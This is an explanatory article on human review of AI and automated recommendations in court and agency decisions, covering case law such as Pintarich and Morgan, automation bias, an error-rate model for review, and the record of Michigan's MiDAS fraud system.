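# Human review of AI recommendations in legal decisions

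## What a recommendation, a decision and a review are in law

Human review of AI recommendations means that a judge or public officer examines what software has proposed in a legal case before the proposal takes effect. Courts use such software to score defendants, summarise files and draft rulings, and agencies that handle benefits, tax or immigration use it for similar work. But many laws leave the final decision to a person.

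A recommendation is a score, a proposed outcome or a draft that software produces and that has no legal effect until an official adopts it. A decision is an act by a judge or official that changes someone's legal position and that the person can challenge. Official usage is looser, so two governments can report on "automated decisions" and mean different things. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), which announces a new inquiry, uses "automated decision-making" to include tools that only assist an official. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, uses the phrase only for solely automated decisions with significant effects. A decision is solely automated if no human had a part in it that counts in law.

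### One file, from application to appeal

Suppose a woman applies to a public agency for a disability benefit with a form and some medical letters. She is the petitioner, the person who asks for a ruling. Software processes the file and proposes a refusal. The proposal does not change her legal position. Nobody has refused her the benefit, so she has nothing to appeal against. An officer with the power to decide then opens the file and may accept, change or reject the proposal. A decision that departs from the proposal is an override. This officer accepts the proposal and records a refusal. The agency writes to the petitioner with its reasons, and she appeals to a tribunal.

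In English law the refusal normally takes effect when the agency tells her of it, not when the officer records it in the file. ICLR's *Regina (Anufrijeva) v Secretary of State for the Home Department and another* (2003) reports that the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, reached that result in 2003 in a case that involved no software. Ms Anufrijeva had claimed asylum and was living on income support. On 20 November 1999, according to the account on rightsnet, a forum for British welfare advisers, a Home Office official noted on an internal file that refusal was appropriate and that the case was "hereby recorded as determined". Her benefit stopped, but the Home Office did not tell her of the refusal until 25 April 2000. The Law Gazette records that a majority of the judges held that fairness required the Home Office to communicate an adverse decision before it could take effect,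 and that she could recover her benefit up to the date of notice. Lord Steyn reasoned that a person who does not know of a decision cannot challenge it in court.

Parliament can displace this rule with express words. In a later case, Escobar, summarised in *Fairness* by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, the court held that a decision could take effect once the authority had notified the person, whether or not the person had read the letter. The time limit for a challenge may run from a different date. Under another statute, the Estates Gazette reports, a majority of the House of Lords held that time ran from the day the minister made his decision, which the stamp on his letter proved, not the day the letter arrived.

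A recommendation comes before all these dates. Australian courts have a test for distinguishing a recommendation from a decision. To be open to challenge under the country's main judicial review statute, a decision must generally be "final or operative and determinative" of an issue. A conclusion reached on the way to the final outcome ordinarily does not qualify. The trial judge applied this test in the case that led to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

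American federal courts used non-final recommendations long before software produced any. Section 636 of govinfo's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, the part of the US Code on the courts, sets out the rules. When a prisoner complains about conditions of confinement, for example, a district judge may ask a magistrate judge, a judicial officer whom the district court appoints, to hold a hearing and submit proposed findings and a recommendation. Every party receives a copy and has fourteen days to object in writing. The district judge must decide afresh any part that a party objects to, but the section doesn't require this for the other parts. The judge may accept, reject or modify the recommendation, hear more evidence or send the matter back.

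The same magistrate judge can also make binding orders. On many pretrial questions, the magistrate judge's ruling stands unless a party shows that it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. If the parties consent, the magistrate judge can also enter a final judgment, and any appeal goes straight to the court of appeals. The magistrate judge may work to the same standard in each case. Whether the text is a recommendation or a decision depends on the power the law gives its author in that matter.

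### The official who answers for the result

The accountable official is the judge or public officer whom the law empowers to decide and who must answer for the result. In a court, this is the judge or panel of judges who hears the case and gives judgment. In an agency, the official is harder to identify, because statutes tend to give the power to the agency's head, who cannot handle every file. Pintarich shows the usual chain of authority. Australian tax law let the Commissioner of Taxation cancel interest on a late tax bill. The Commissioner delegated that power to Deputy Commissioners, and Mr Celantano, an officer in the Hobart office, had authority to use it in a Deputy Commissioner's name.

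Each link in that chain needed legal authority because of the rule against delegation, under which an officer who is given a power by law may not hand it to someone else unless the law allows it. The *Law Commission Consultation Response* (2021) from the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, lists this rule among those that apply to automated decisions, along with the ban on "fettering". An official fetters a power by deciding in advance how to use it regardless of the case, for instance by committing to always follow a certain score.

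Some legislatures have expressly allowed software to make official decisions. Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 lets a computer program make decisions that count as the agency's own. Section 35a of Germany's general administrative procedure statute allows fully automated administrative acts only if a specific legal provision permits the automation and the authority has no discretion in the matter (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, *Germany*, 2026). German law places few such limits on software that only prepares or suggests an outcome. England and Wales have no general statute on automated decisions by agencies. The Law Commission, the official body that proposes changes to the law there, says in its work plan, the *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), that "fundamental legal questions" remain unanswered, including whether an agency may lawfully use an automated system to carry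 out a particular statutory function.

A petitioner may not learn which official was accountable for a decision. The German tax code (*Second Chapter. Administrative acts*, in translation) requires a written administrative act to carry the signature or name of the head of the authority, a deputy or someone the head has appointed, but it exempts acts issued on a standard form or with automated help.

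The official also has a duty to give reasons, and must state the facts and the rule on which the outcome rests so that the petitioner can see what to dispute and a tribunal can test it. A score alone does not give the officer in the benefit case any facts or rule to state in the letter. The official must also respect the right to be heard. Before deciding against someone, the official must give that person a fair chance to learn the case against them and answer it.

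Legislators have sometimes relaxed both duties for machine-made acts. Germany's procedure statute of 1976 contains an exception to each for acts that an authority issues with automated equipment. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer argue that courts and agencies should read these exceptions narrowly, and note that a leading commentary already calls the exception for reasons "dead law". They add that reasons are especially useful where automation makes it hard to see how a result was reached. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that some US state governments using algorithms failed to tell people that a decision had been made, explained it inadequately or gave too little information about how to appeal.

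### Four kinds of output

Reviewers checking an AI system's work need to read different material depending on what the system produced. A summary, unlike the other outputs, doesn't propose anything, but it still influences the result when an official decides from it without reading the file.

| Output | Example | What the reviewer has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A risk score: a number or category that predicts, say, whether a defendant will miss court | The data about this person that went into the score, set against the file; what the score predicts and for which population; relevant facts that the software never received |
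| Summary | A two-page digest of a long medical history | The documents themselves, because an omission leaves no mark on the summary |
| Proposed outcome | "Refuse the claim" | The application, the evidence, the legal rule and any grounds that come with the proposal |
| Full draft | A ruling complete with facts, reasons and order | Everything needed for a proposed outcome, plus each cited source and each argument that the petitioner made |

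Courts have begun to sort these uses by risk. A 2026 article from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, reproduces a scheme from the National Center for State Courts, which advises state judges. The scheme rates drafting opinions as moderate risk, meaning that courts should actively verify the drafts' accuracy. Pretrial risk scores and sentencing recommendations are high risk, so a human should review them and make the final decision. Automated decisions about imprisonment are in a category where courts should not use AI at all. Because the scale measures the danger to a person's rights, it is a poor guide to the reviewer's workload. For example, a draft opinion ranks below a risk score but takes far longer to check.

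In the same article's examples of missed checks, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out nonexistent allegations, misstated case outcomes and invented quotations. Such errors may not be apparent from reading a fluent draft, so someone has to check it against the case file and the cited judgments.

### Automation bias and nominal review

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe how it could lead civil servants to stop exercising the discretion the law gives them and accept whatever the algorithm suggests. Researchers ran a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to test how strongly a recommendation influences judges in practice.

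In nominal review, the official approves the recommendation without examining the case. The official may not particularly trust the software but have too many files to review properly. This differs from automation bias, in which an official may read the whole file and still give the recommendation too much weight. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both leave an approval on the file.

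Section 50A of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, which governs law-enforcement bodies and came fully into force in February 2026, treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018). An empty approval therefore does not count as human involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, written for employers, says that meaningful involvement requires a human who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. Both conditions concern what the reviewer could do, so an official who has the authority but never uses it might formally satisfy them. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently.

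Pintarich raises the harder problem of whether an official who has not read a text has decided anything. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about $1.16 million, of which roughly $335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official, Mr Celantano, keyed some details into a template system, which generated a letter that he did not read before it went out. The letter accepted a lump sum of $839,115.43 and described that figure as including interest. Mr Pintarich relied on the letter to borrow the money from a bank and paid on time, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest.

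Two of the three judges held that the office had never decided to cancel the interest. They reasoned that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and that Mr Celantano had reached no conclusion on the interest. They accepted that the result might look unfair. Justice Kerr dissented because an officer with authority had sent a letter that anyone would take for a decision. He saw no difference between this and an official signing a dictated letter without checking it. He added that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*), so the majority's ruling stood. According to Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative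 Law*, the case calls into question how far traditional administrative law still suits automated processes.

The ruling applies to nominal review only by analogy. The software filled in a form letter and weighed no evidence, and the majority called the facts unusual. Mr Celantano also meant to send something different from what went out, whereas an official who approves a recommendation without examining it still intends to adopt it. A court could well find that the official made a decision, though perhaps a flawed one.

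### Review before effect, appeal after it

Lawyers use the word "review" for checks made both before and after a decision takes effect. Human review of a recommendation happens before. Afterwards, the petitioner may ask the agency to reconsider, which many agencies also call a review. The petitioner may then appeal to a tribunal or ask a court for judicial review, in which the court examines whether the agency acted lawfully. The Law Commission observes that internal reconsideration settles many more social security, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do, and that appeals in some areas still succeed at a high rate.

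The first difference for the woman with the benefit claim is who has to act. If the officer catches a mistake before the refusal goes out, she doesn't have to do anything and may never hear of it. Once the refusal has taken effect, she has to receive the letter, understand it and start a challenge within the time limit, probably without the money in the meantime. Lyons and colleagues name cost, time and not knowing one's rights as barriers to going to court.

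Petitioners can sometimes take part before the decision too. They have fourteen days to object to a magistrate judge's recommendation, and the legal scholar Marco Almada, whose work Lyons and colleagues discuss, wants designers to build the means of challenge into automated systems from the start. A single case can also involve both review before a decision and a challenge after one. When software recommends how a court should rule on an appeal, the judge reviews that recommendation before it takes effect, but the petitioner is already challenging an earlier decision.

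## A wrongly rejected appeal: why an official must check the recommendation

The woman whose disability benefit the agency refused has now appealed to a tribunal, which also uses software. Her case is invented, including the rule and the figures. The rule gives the benefit to anyone who cannot walk 50 metres repeatedly and without severe pain. The agency refused her claim because an examiner once watched her walk 60 metres. Her only ground of appeal is that she can walk that far once, but then has to lie down for the rest of the day. A hospital consultant confirmed this in a letter, but it reached the tribunal as a poor scan that the software could not read. The software's draft ruling compares the 60 metres she walked with the 50-metre threshold and recommends dismissing the appeal.

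Her appeal should succeed. A judge who opens the file will find the letter within minutes, because the appeal form refers to it. If the judge signs the draft without opening the file, her appeal will fail, and the ruling she receives will look complete.

Some courts and agencies already use or plan such tools. Brazil's higher courts have software that drafts rulings on appeals. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in the US state of Nevada for a tool that would use hearing transcripts and evidence to recommend whether to approve, deny or modify unemployment benefit claims. A human referee would sign or revise each recommendation. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. In five minutes, a referee could read the draft but would rarely have time to read the transcript too.

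### What the petitioner loses if nobody checks

Two treaties set the basic standard for a fair hearing. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal in disputes over their civil rights and in criminal cases against them. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, contains a similar guarantee. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the Convention, counts most welfare benefits as civil rights, so Article 6 would protect the woman in any state bound by the Convention.

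Neither treaty expressly requires the judge to be human. In *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (2026), Farooqui argues that both imply it, since the drafters of the European Convention in 1950 had no reason to spell it out. He cites a report to the UN General Assembly in which the special rapporteur on the independence of judges wrote that the right to such a tribunal "requires access to a human judge". He also notes that European courts have not yet had to rule on an AI judge, so his argument is not settled law. The woman's complaint doesn't depend on it, because her tribunal has a human judge, who did not look at her case.

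The first right at stake is the right to be heard. The registry filed her letter, but nobody with the power to act on it read it.

She also has a right to a reasoned ruling, which the European Court derives from Article 6. An appeal court may keep its reasons short and adopt those of the body below. But in *Helle v Finland* (1997) the Court held that an appeal court that does this must have addressed the essential issues, not merely endorsed the earlier findings. The software's draft fails that test because it gives orderly reasons for a point she doesn't dispute, that she once walked 60 metres.

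Article 13 of the Convention and Article 2 of the Covenant require an effective remedy only for breaches of the rights in those treaties, and a mistaken refusal of benefit is not necessarily such a breach. The Covenant and a protocol to the Convention guarantee an appeal to people convicted of crimes, but not to benefit claimants, so the woman's right of appeal comes from ordinary national law. Once a state has set up an appeal court, though, its proceedings must meet the standard of Article 6, as the European Court held in *Delcourt v Belgium* (1970). If the state offers her an appeal but lets nobody examine it, she has no real remedy.

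### Why the error costs more on appeal

When the agency officer first refused the claim, the woman could still correct the mistake fairly easily by appealing. She has now used that appeal. In many systems, a further appeal needs permission and covers only errors of law, and an unread letter looks at first like a dispute about facts. She would have to work out, from a ruling that doesn't mention the letter, that the tribunal never considered it, and then argue that this was a legal error, quite possibly without a lawyer.

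Claimants whom the agency treated correctly have less reason to appeal, so mistaken refusals are probably more common among appeals than among refusals generally. The Law Commission's remark that appeals in some areas succeed at a high rate is consistent with this. A tool's mistakes on appeals therefore affect the group most likely to include people the agency has already wrongly refused.

The tool may even repeat the original mistake. If its developers trained it on the agency's past refusals, and those refusals rested on a single measured walk, the software will have learned to associate a 60-metre walk with a rejected claim. Its recommendation to reject the appeal would then repeat the error while appearing to confirm the first decision. The agency can also cite how few appeals it loses as evidence that its first decisions are sound.

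Higher courts have a further reason to be careful because their rulings on appeal shape the law for later cases. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, warns that translating rules and procedures into algorithms gives them a new kind of permanence. Courts that follow precedent are already slow to change, and she expects systems that combine judges with AI to make them slower. A petitioner with a good argument that an old rule is wrong would be at a disadvantage if the AI had been trained on cases decided under that rule.

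### When checking reduces errors

As an invented example, suppose the tribunal receives 10,000 appeals in a year, and 2,000 of them deserve to succeed. The tool recommends rejecting 200 of those 2,000. Judges review every recommendation and catch half of these mistakes, so 100 people lose appeals they should have won. Without review, all 200 would lose.

For simplicity, suppose also that the tool correctly recommends rejecting all of the other 8,000 appeals. It is then right in 98% of cases, and its supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. But it still recommends rejecting the appeals of one in ten people who have a good case.

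Review can do damage too, because a judge who disagrees with the tool may be the one who is wrong. Whether review helps overall depends on three quantities:

- e, the share of the tool's recommendations that are wrong
- c, the share of those wrong recommendations that reviewers catch
- o, the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly override

Without review, the share of cases that end wrongly is e. With review, it is e × (1 − c), for the mistakes that reviewers miss, plus (1 − e) × o, for the mistakes that they add. Review therefore lowers the total only if

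e × c > (1 − e) × o

This assumes that each appeal has only two possible outcomes, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right result. In the invented tribunal, e is 2% and reviewers fix 100 errors. They lose the whole gain if they also wrongly override 100, or about 1%, of the 9,800 correct recommendations.

The table gives the highest value of o at which review still breaks even.

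| Tool's error rate (e) | Reviewers catch 20% of errors | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Reviewers who catch half of the errors must keep o below about 2.6% when the tool is wrong 5% of the time, and below about 0.5% when it is wrong 1% of the time. Equivalently, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one at a 5% error rate, and more than 99 times as likely at a 1% error rate. This is difficult because right and wrong recommendations can look much the same on the page.

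If a reviewer approves every recommendation, c and o are both zero. The tool's errors remain, and the tribunal still pays for the reviewer's time. A reviewer who overrides recommendations at random does harm unless the tool is wrong more than half the time.

Real values of c and o are hard to find, because someone has to establish the right answer independently of both the tool and the reviewer. The Dane County trial measured how often officials depart from a recommendation, which is easier to measure than how often they are right to do so.

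The condition also gives every error equal weight, which a tribunal may not want. Suppose that judges review only the 8,200 recommended rejections and again rescue 100 good appeals. If a wrong rejection is no worse than a wrongly allowed appeal, they break even when they wrongly allow 1.25% of the 8,000 unfounded appeals. If a wrong rejection is five times as bad, they break even at 6.25%. Giving wrong rejections more weight is easy to defend when a sick person is appealing against a public agency, but harder in a dispute between two private parties, where a wrongly allowed appeal harms the opponent.

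This argument for review rests on accuracy, so it weakens as tools improve. If the tool's error rate fell to 0.1%, it would get 10 of the 10,000 appeals wrong. Reviewers who caught half of these errors would correct five cases, but if they also overrode 1% of the correct recommendations, they would create about 100 new errors. Anyone who still wanted a judge to check every case would need a reason other than accuracy.

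### Authority: "The one who decides must hear"

One such reason is that the law gives a particular person the power to decide. The leading American case on what that person must do is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that market agencies could charge for selling animals at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute allowed this only after a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony, and an Acting Secretary heard the oral argument. The Secretary then signed the order, which included the words "careful consideration of the entire record". In fifty lawsuits the market agencies alleged that he had read neither the evidence nor their briefs, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff.

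The government argued that courts should presume officials are conscientious, that it was enough for officials to take full legal responsibility for their decisions, and that requiring the Secretary to go through the record himself would make the statute unworkable. A tribunal that signs drafts written by software could use the same defence equally well.

The Court disagreed. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the law treats an officer's findings as conclusive on the assumption that the officer has considered the evidence and reached a conclusion from it. An officer who has considered neither evidence nor argument cannot perform that duty, so "the one who decides must hear." The recital in the order did not settle the matter, because otherwise an agency could evade the statute just by asserting that it had complied. The Court sent the case back so that the market agencies could try to prove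 their allegations.

Hughes distinguished this from the rule against delegation. If the official who heard the argument had also made the order, the only issue would have been whether the Secretary could delegate the task to him. The fault was that the Secretary decided a case that only the other official had heard. A judge who signs an unread draft is in the Secretary's position. The software has no power to decide the case, and the judge who does has not considered the evidence that the software processed.

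Under the ruling, assistants may make inquiries and competent subordinates may sift and analyse the evidence, as long as the officer who decides then considers and appraises it. By analogy, Morgan would let software sort the woman's file and flag the important documents. It is less clear whether a judge who reads only a machine's summary has "considered" the evidence. Hughes called the requirements "not technical" and did not say how much the Secretary had to read himself, but he was thinking of human assistants, whom a Secretary can question. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe wants a stricter rule. In a 2021 paper quoted by Farooqui, it called for a ban on judges delegating even part of their decision-making power to an AI tool.

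Morgan is also limited as a precedent because the Court was interpreting one statute, and it stressed that setting these fees was more like a judicial proceeding than ordinary administration. Much routine agency work does not fit that description.

The rule has also proved hard to enforce. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order because the market agencies had not had a full hearing. The Secretary had adopted findings that officials on the government's side had drafted and that the market agencies had never seen. But the Court added that it was not its function to probe the Secretary's mental processes. The dispute came back in 1941, after the trial court had let the market agencies question the Secretary about how he had studied the record. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have allowed this, since judges may not be questioned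 that way either.

A petitioner who suspects nominal review therefore has a right but little means of proving the breach. Software might change this a little, because a case-management system can record when a judge opened a document and how long it stayed open, and reading the log doesn't require questioning the judge. It is uncertain whether an American court would order an agency to hand over the log.

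### Responsibility and reasons

If a judge wrongly rejects an appeal, a higher court may reverse the ruling and criticise the judge by name. In a serious case the judge may face discipline. None of this can happen to software, so a petitioner who wants someone to answer for the result needs a human official.

A signature alone makes the judge responsible only in form. If the woman's judge had five minutes for each file, blaming the judge for missing the consultant's letter would mainly protect whoever set the workload or chose the tool. The argument from responsibility therefore supports review only by someone with the time, documents and authority to do it properly.

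Crootof accepts that human judges are black boxes too. She notes that they can be inconsistent and tired, and that juvenile court judges have given harsher sentences after the local football team lost unexpectedly. But human judges must give reasons for their decisions, and a judge who cannot find a lawful justification for a result may not impose it. To reject the woman's appeal in a ruling written from scratch, the judge would have to explain why the consultant's letter makes no difference, and there is no good explanation. If the software drafts the ruling, the judge only has to find nothing wrong with a text that never mentions the letter.

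The arguments from authority, responsibility and reasons would hold even if the tool were right 999 times in 1,000. But in the earlier example with an error rate of 0.1%, review added about 95 errors to the tribunal's decisions. Someone who defends reviewing a tool that accurate has to tell the people who lost those cases that having a human judgment was worth the additional errors.

A legislature can give software the power to decide, as Australia has for business names, and the argument from authority then no longer applies. The other two arguments depend less on the current law, because the petitioner will still want to know why she lost and whom she can hold to account.

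### The case against requiring a human

The best-known academic critique of a right to a human decision is by the legal scholar Aziz Huq. His article, *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), notes that European law has embraced such a right and that American law is moving the same way, although no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq considers the possible justifications for the right and finds each inadequate. He would prefer a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and suggests that people may have a stronger claim to a "well-calibrated machine decision". But governments have not followed him. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed human review of important automated decisions, such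 as judicial rulings.

Huq has a strong case on accuracy, and the error condition supports him. Review by a careless or overconfident official can make decisions worse. In a related argument, Langford (2020) asks critics of automated justice to provide evidence and to consider the trade-off between human and machine failure.

But a right to a better decision is of little use unless someone can tell which decision was better. The tribunal can learn its tool's error rate only if competent people decide some of the same appeals without seeing the recommendation. They need to decide only a sample, so this doesn't justify a check in every case. The better answer to Huq is specific to appeals. He writes about state decisions in general, and someone who receives a bad one from a machine at first instance can often appeal to a human. The woman is already at that stage. If the tribunal's judge does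 not look at her file, she may have no one else to appeal to.

Experiments by Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran offer further evidence of human error. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a fictional war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's ruling agreed with precedent. The model followed precedent regardless of sympathy, while the judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a civil dispute about which state's law applied. By Posner and Saran's count, the model reached the legally correct result every time and federal judges did so about half the time.

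If judges override correct recommendations as often as that suggests, few tribunals could meet the error condition. But the experiments don't reproduce the problem in the woman's case, where the software never received the contents of the letter. An experimental file is short and contains everything that matters. It is also debatable whether a judge who responds to sympathy has made a mistake. Some legal rules leave no room for sympathy, but others give the judge discretion so that the person's circumstances can count.

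Another reply to Posner and Saran is that comparing results is the wrong test. In a judgment, an official whom the public has empowered to apply the law explains how they applied it in this case. A program can produce text that looks the same without going through that process. This reply has some force, but less than its supporters may think, because judges sometimes reach a conclusion first and compose the reasons afterwards, and the losing party can only read the text. Even then, having to justify a result is a practical restraint on the person who must do it.

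One objection to this check is that the public will come to accept decisions made by machines. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who headed civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, expects this. But Lord Sumption, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, predicts that people will accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026) reports the newspaper article in which he wrote this. He also argued that judging cannot be "reduced to mere analytical logic", because impressions and moral and emotional responses matter too. A judge who uses AI material must therefore check it for nuance, context and moral sensitivity as well as accuracy.

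Both men are making predictions, and a survey experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, which Crootof cites, partly supports each of them. The more AI was involved in a decision, the less legitimate people thought it, but either notifying people or adding human oversight removed this effect. If that finding holds for courts, nominal human review would satisfy the public about as well as real review. Public acceptance is therefore a poor measure of whether a check does any good. Vos's position is also closer to Sumption's than it seems. In a 2023 speech he made it a condition of machine decisions that the parties could always appeal to a human judge. On that view, a person at the tribunal has to examine the woman's case.

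Some critics of AI judges also object to the duty to review, because they deny that a tool which merely assists is any safer. People tend to assume that software reasons as they do, so they look for the mistakes a person would make and miss the others. Their attention drops when they monitor a system that is usually right, and their own skill fades when they no longer do the work. The court may also buy a weaker tool than it would ever allow to decide alone, on the assumption that the judge will catch the errors. Crootof likewise warns that pairing judges with AI creates new problems of trusting the tool too much or too little. The tool can then in effect decide cases, without the statute and testing that would have been required to give it that power openly.

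Nevada's plan shows how a procedure can push in that direction. According to AUSPUBLAW, the department investigates the discrepancy whenever a referee revises a recommendation. That may discourage careless overrides and so keep o low, but it also makes correcting a real mistake less convenient, which lowers c. Requiring a short written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing would not push the referee either way.

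This objection is largely right about drafts and proposed outcomes, where it is hard to tell afterwards which part of the ruling was the judge's. One response is to assign each whole task to either software or the judge. Software can transcribe hearings, sort documents and check deadlines, none of which needs a judge, while the judge weighs the evidence and applies the law. Where the two kinds of work can't be separated, the court should decide openly whether a person or a machine does the task, even if that means not using AI for it.

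In the woman's appeal, the software would report a page it could not read and put it at the top of the file. The judge would read her ground of appeal and the consultant's letter, and reach a provisional view before seeing any recommendation. The tribunal would then save far less time than Nevada hoped to save.

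## Michigan's unemployment agency: fraud findings made without a human

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. Most of the fraud findings were solely automated, with no official looking at the file before the agency imposed a penalty and began to collect it. The state later re-examined more than 62,000 of the findings. Staff had been involved in about a third of these, which allows a rough comparison between findings made with and without a person.

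### From a flag to a seized tax refund

A detailed account of the process appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, an opinion in a lawsuit that five claimants brought against two of the project's contractors and several individuals. The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It applied "logic trees", fixed if-then rules that the agency supplied and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, programmed. A fully automated case went through these steps:

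1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers had paid with the benefits that people had claimed, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen online correspondence had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer came in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers had the same effect, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.
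4. MiDAS issued the finding, usually at night, with notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for the whole sum with interest. If the claimant still did not pay, it arranged for the state and federal tax authorities to hand over the person's tax refunds. When the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

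A finding of fraud required intent, but MiDAS could not tell a lie from a mistake. It treated a failure to answer its questionnaires as an admission, although people had many other reasons for not answering. In an earlier opinion in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described questionnaires that the system failed to send or posted to online accounts that people had stopped using. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so many of the people it flagged no longer received benefits and had little reason to log in.

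Those who did see the questionnaire learned little from it, because the agency had replaced an older form with one that left out the facts behind the suspicion and the warning that silence would lead to a finding of fraud. One yes-or-no question, quoted in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst.*, another opinion in the litigation, was whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The notices that followed were confusing too. Two had the same title and form number but different contents. In the main notice, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had meant to deceive it.

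Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, had collected benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer reported that she had quit voluntarily, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not respond, and on that basis the agency used MiDAS a year later to find that she had committed fraud. It charged her $7,095 for the benefits plus a $28,380 penalty. She discovered the full amount when she checked her credit report while considering bankruptcy. She admitted that she had deleted emails from the agency and ignored letters in her account because she was no longer claiming. Ignoring the messages was careless, but it is not evidence that she had lied about why she left her job.

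### The examiner whom the agency left out

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that helped plan the project, suggested to the agency that MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review. Michigan law also seemed to assume that a person would be involved, since the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936) requires the agency to designate representatives who examine claims and make a determination on the facts. But the agency wanted software that would decide as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a later appeal ruling in the same litigation.

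CSG's version might not have protected claimants very well either, because examiners would have had good reasons to approve whatever MiDAS recommended. An examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval to override it, an obstacle like the one in Nevada's plan. The firm also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh. It proposed removing some of the questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as the option to say that the overpayment resulted from a mistake.

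### A second look at 62,784 cases

The agency stopped making automated fraud decisions in August 2015. In the settlement of a separate federal lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the fraud findings. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the review's final results for everyone who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The numbers of reversals in the table are calculated from the percentages in that document.

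| How the agency reached the finding | Cases re-examined | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The agency set aside $20.8 million for refunds. In most of the reversed cases, it concluded that the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. These claimants still owed the overpayment, but not a penalty of up to four times that amount. Most of the errors were therefore about intent, which MiDAS could not assess.

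Many accounts of the case give a higher error rate, 93%. That figure comes from a first review in 2016, which covered only some of the cases and found that 20,965 automated findings were not fraud (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a law review article from Stanford, applies the 93% to nearly 40,000 accused applicants, but the final figure for decisions by computer alone was 85%. The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This implies a similar error rate, but it probably overstates how often the system was wrong overall, because mistaken decisions are over-represented among appeals.

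All the review figures come from the agency checking its own work under pressure from courts and politicians, so it might have reversed doubtful cases to get rid of them. Even so, an 85% reversal rate is too high for this to explain much of it.

### Staff who followed the same rules

The findings that involved an investigator failed re-examination about half as often as the others, but more than two in five still failed. This comparison does not isolate the effect of human review, because the agency did not send cases to investigators at random, and those cases may have been easier or harder than the rest. The re-examination also covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so the figures leave out cases in which an investigator reviewed a flag and cleared the claimant. The figures therefore do not show the share of errors that reviewers catch, which the error condition for useful review requires.

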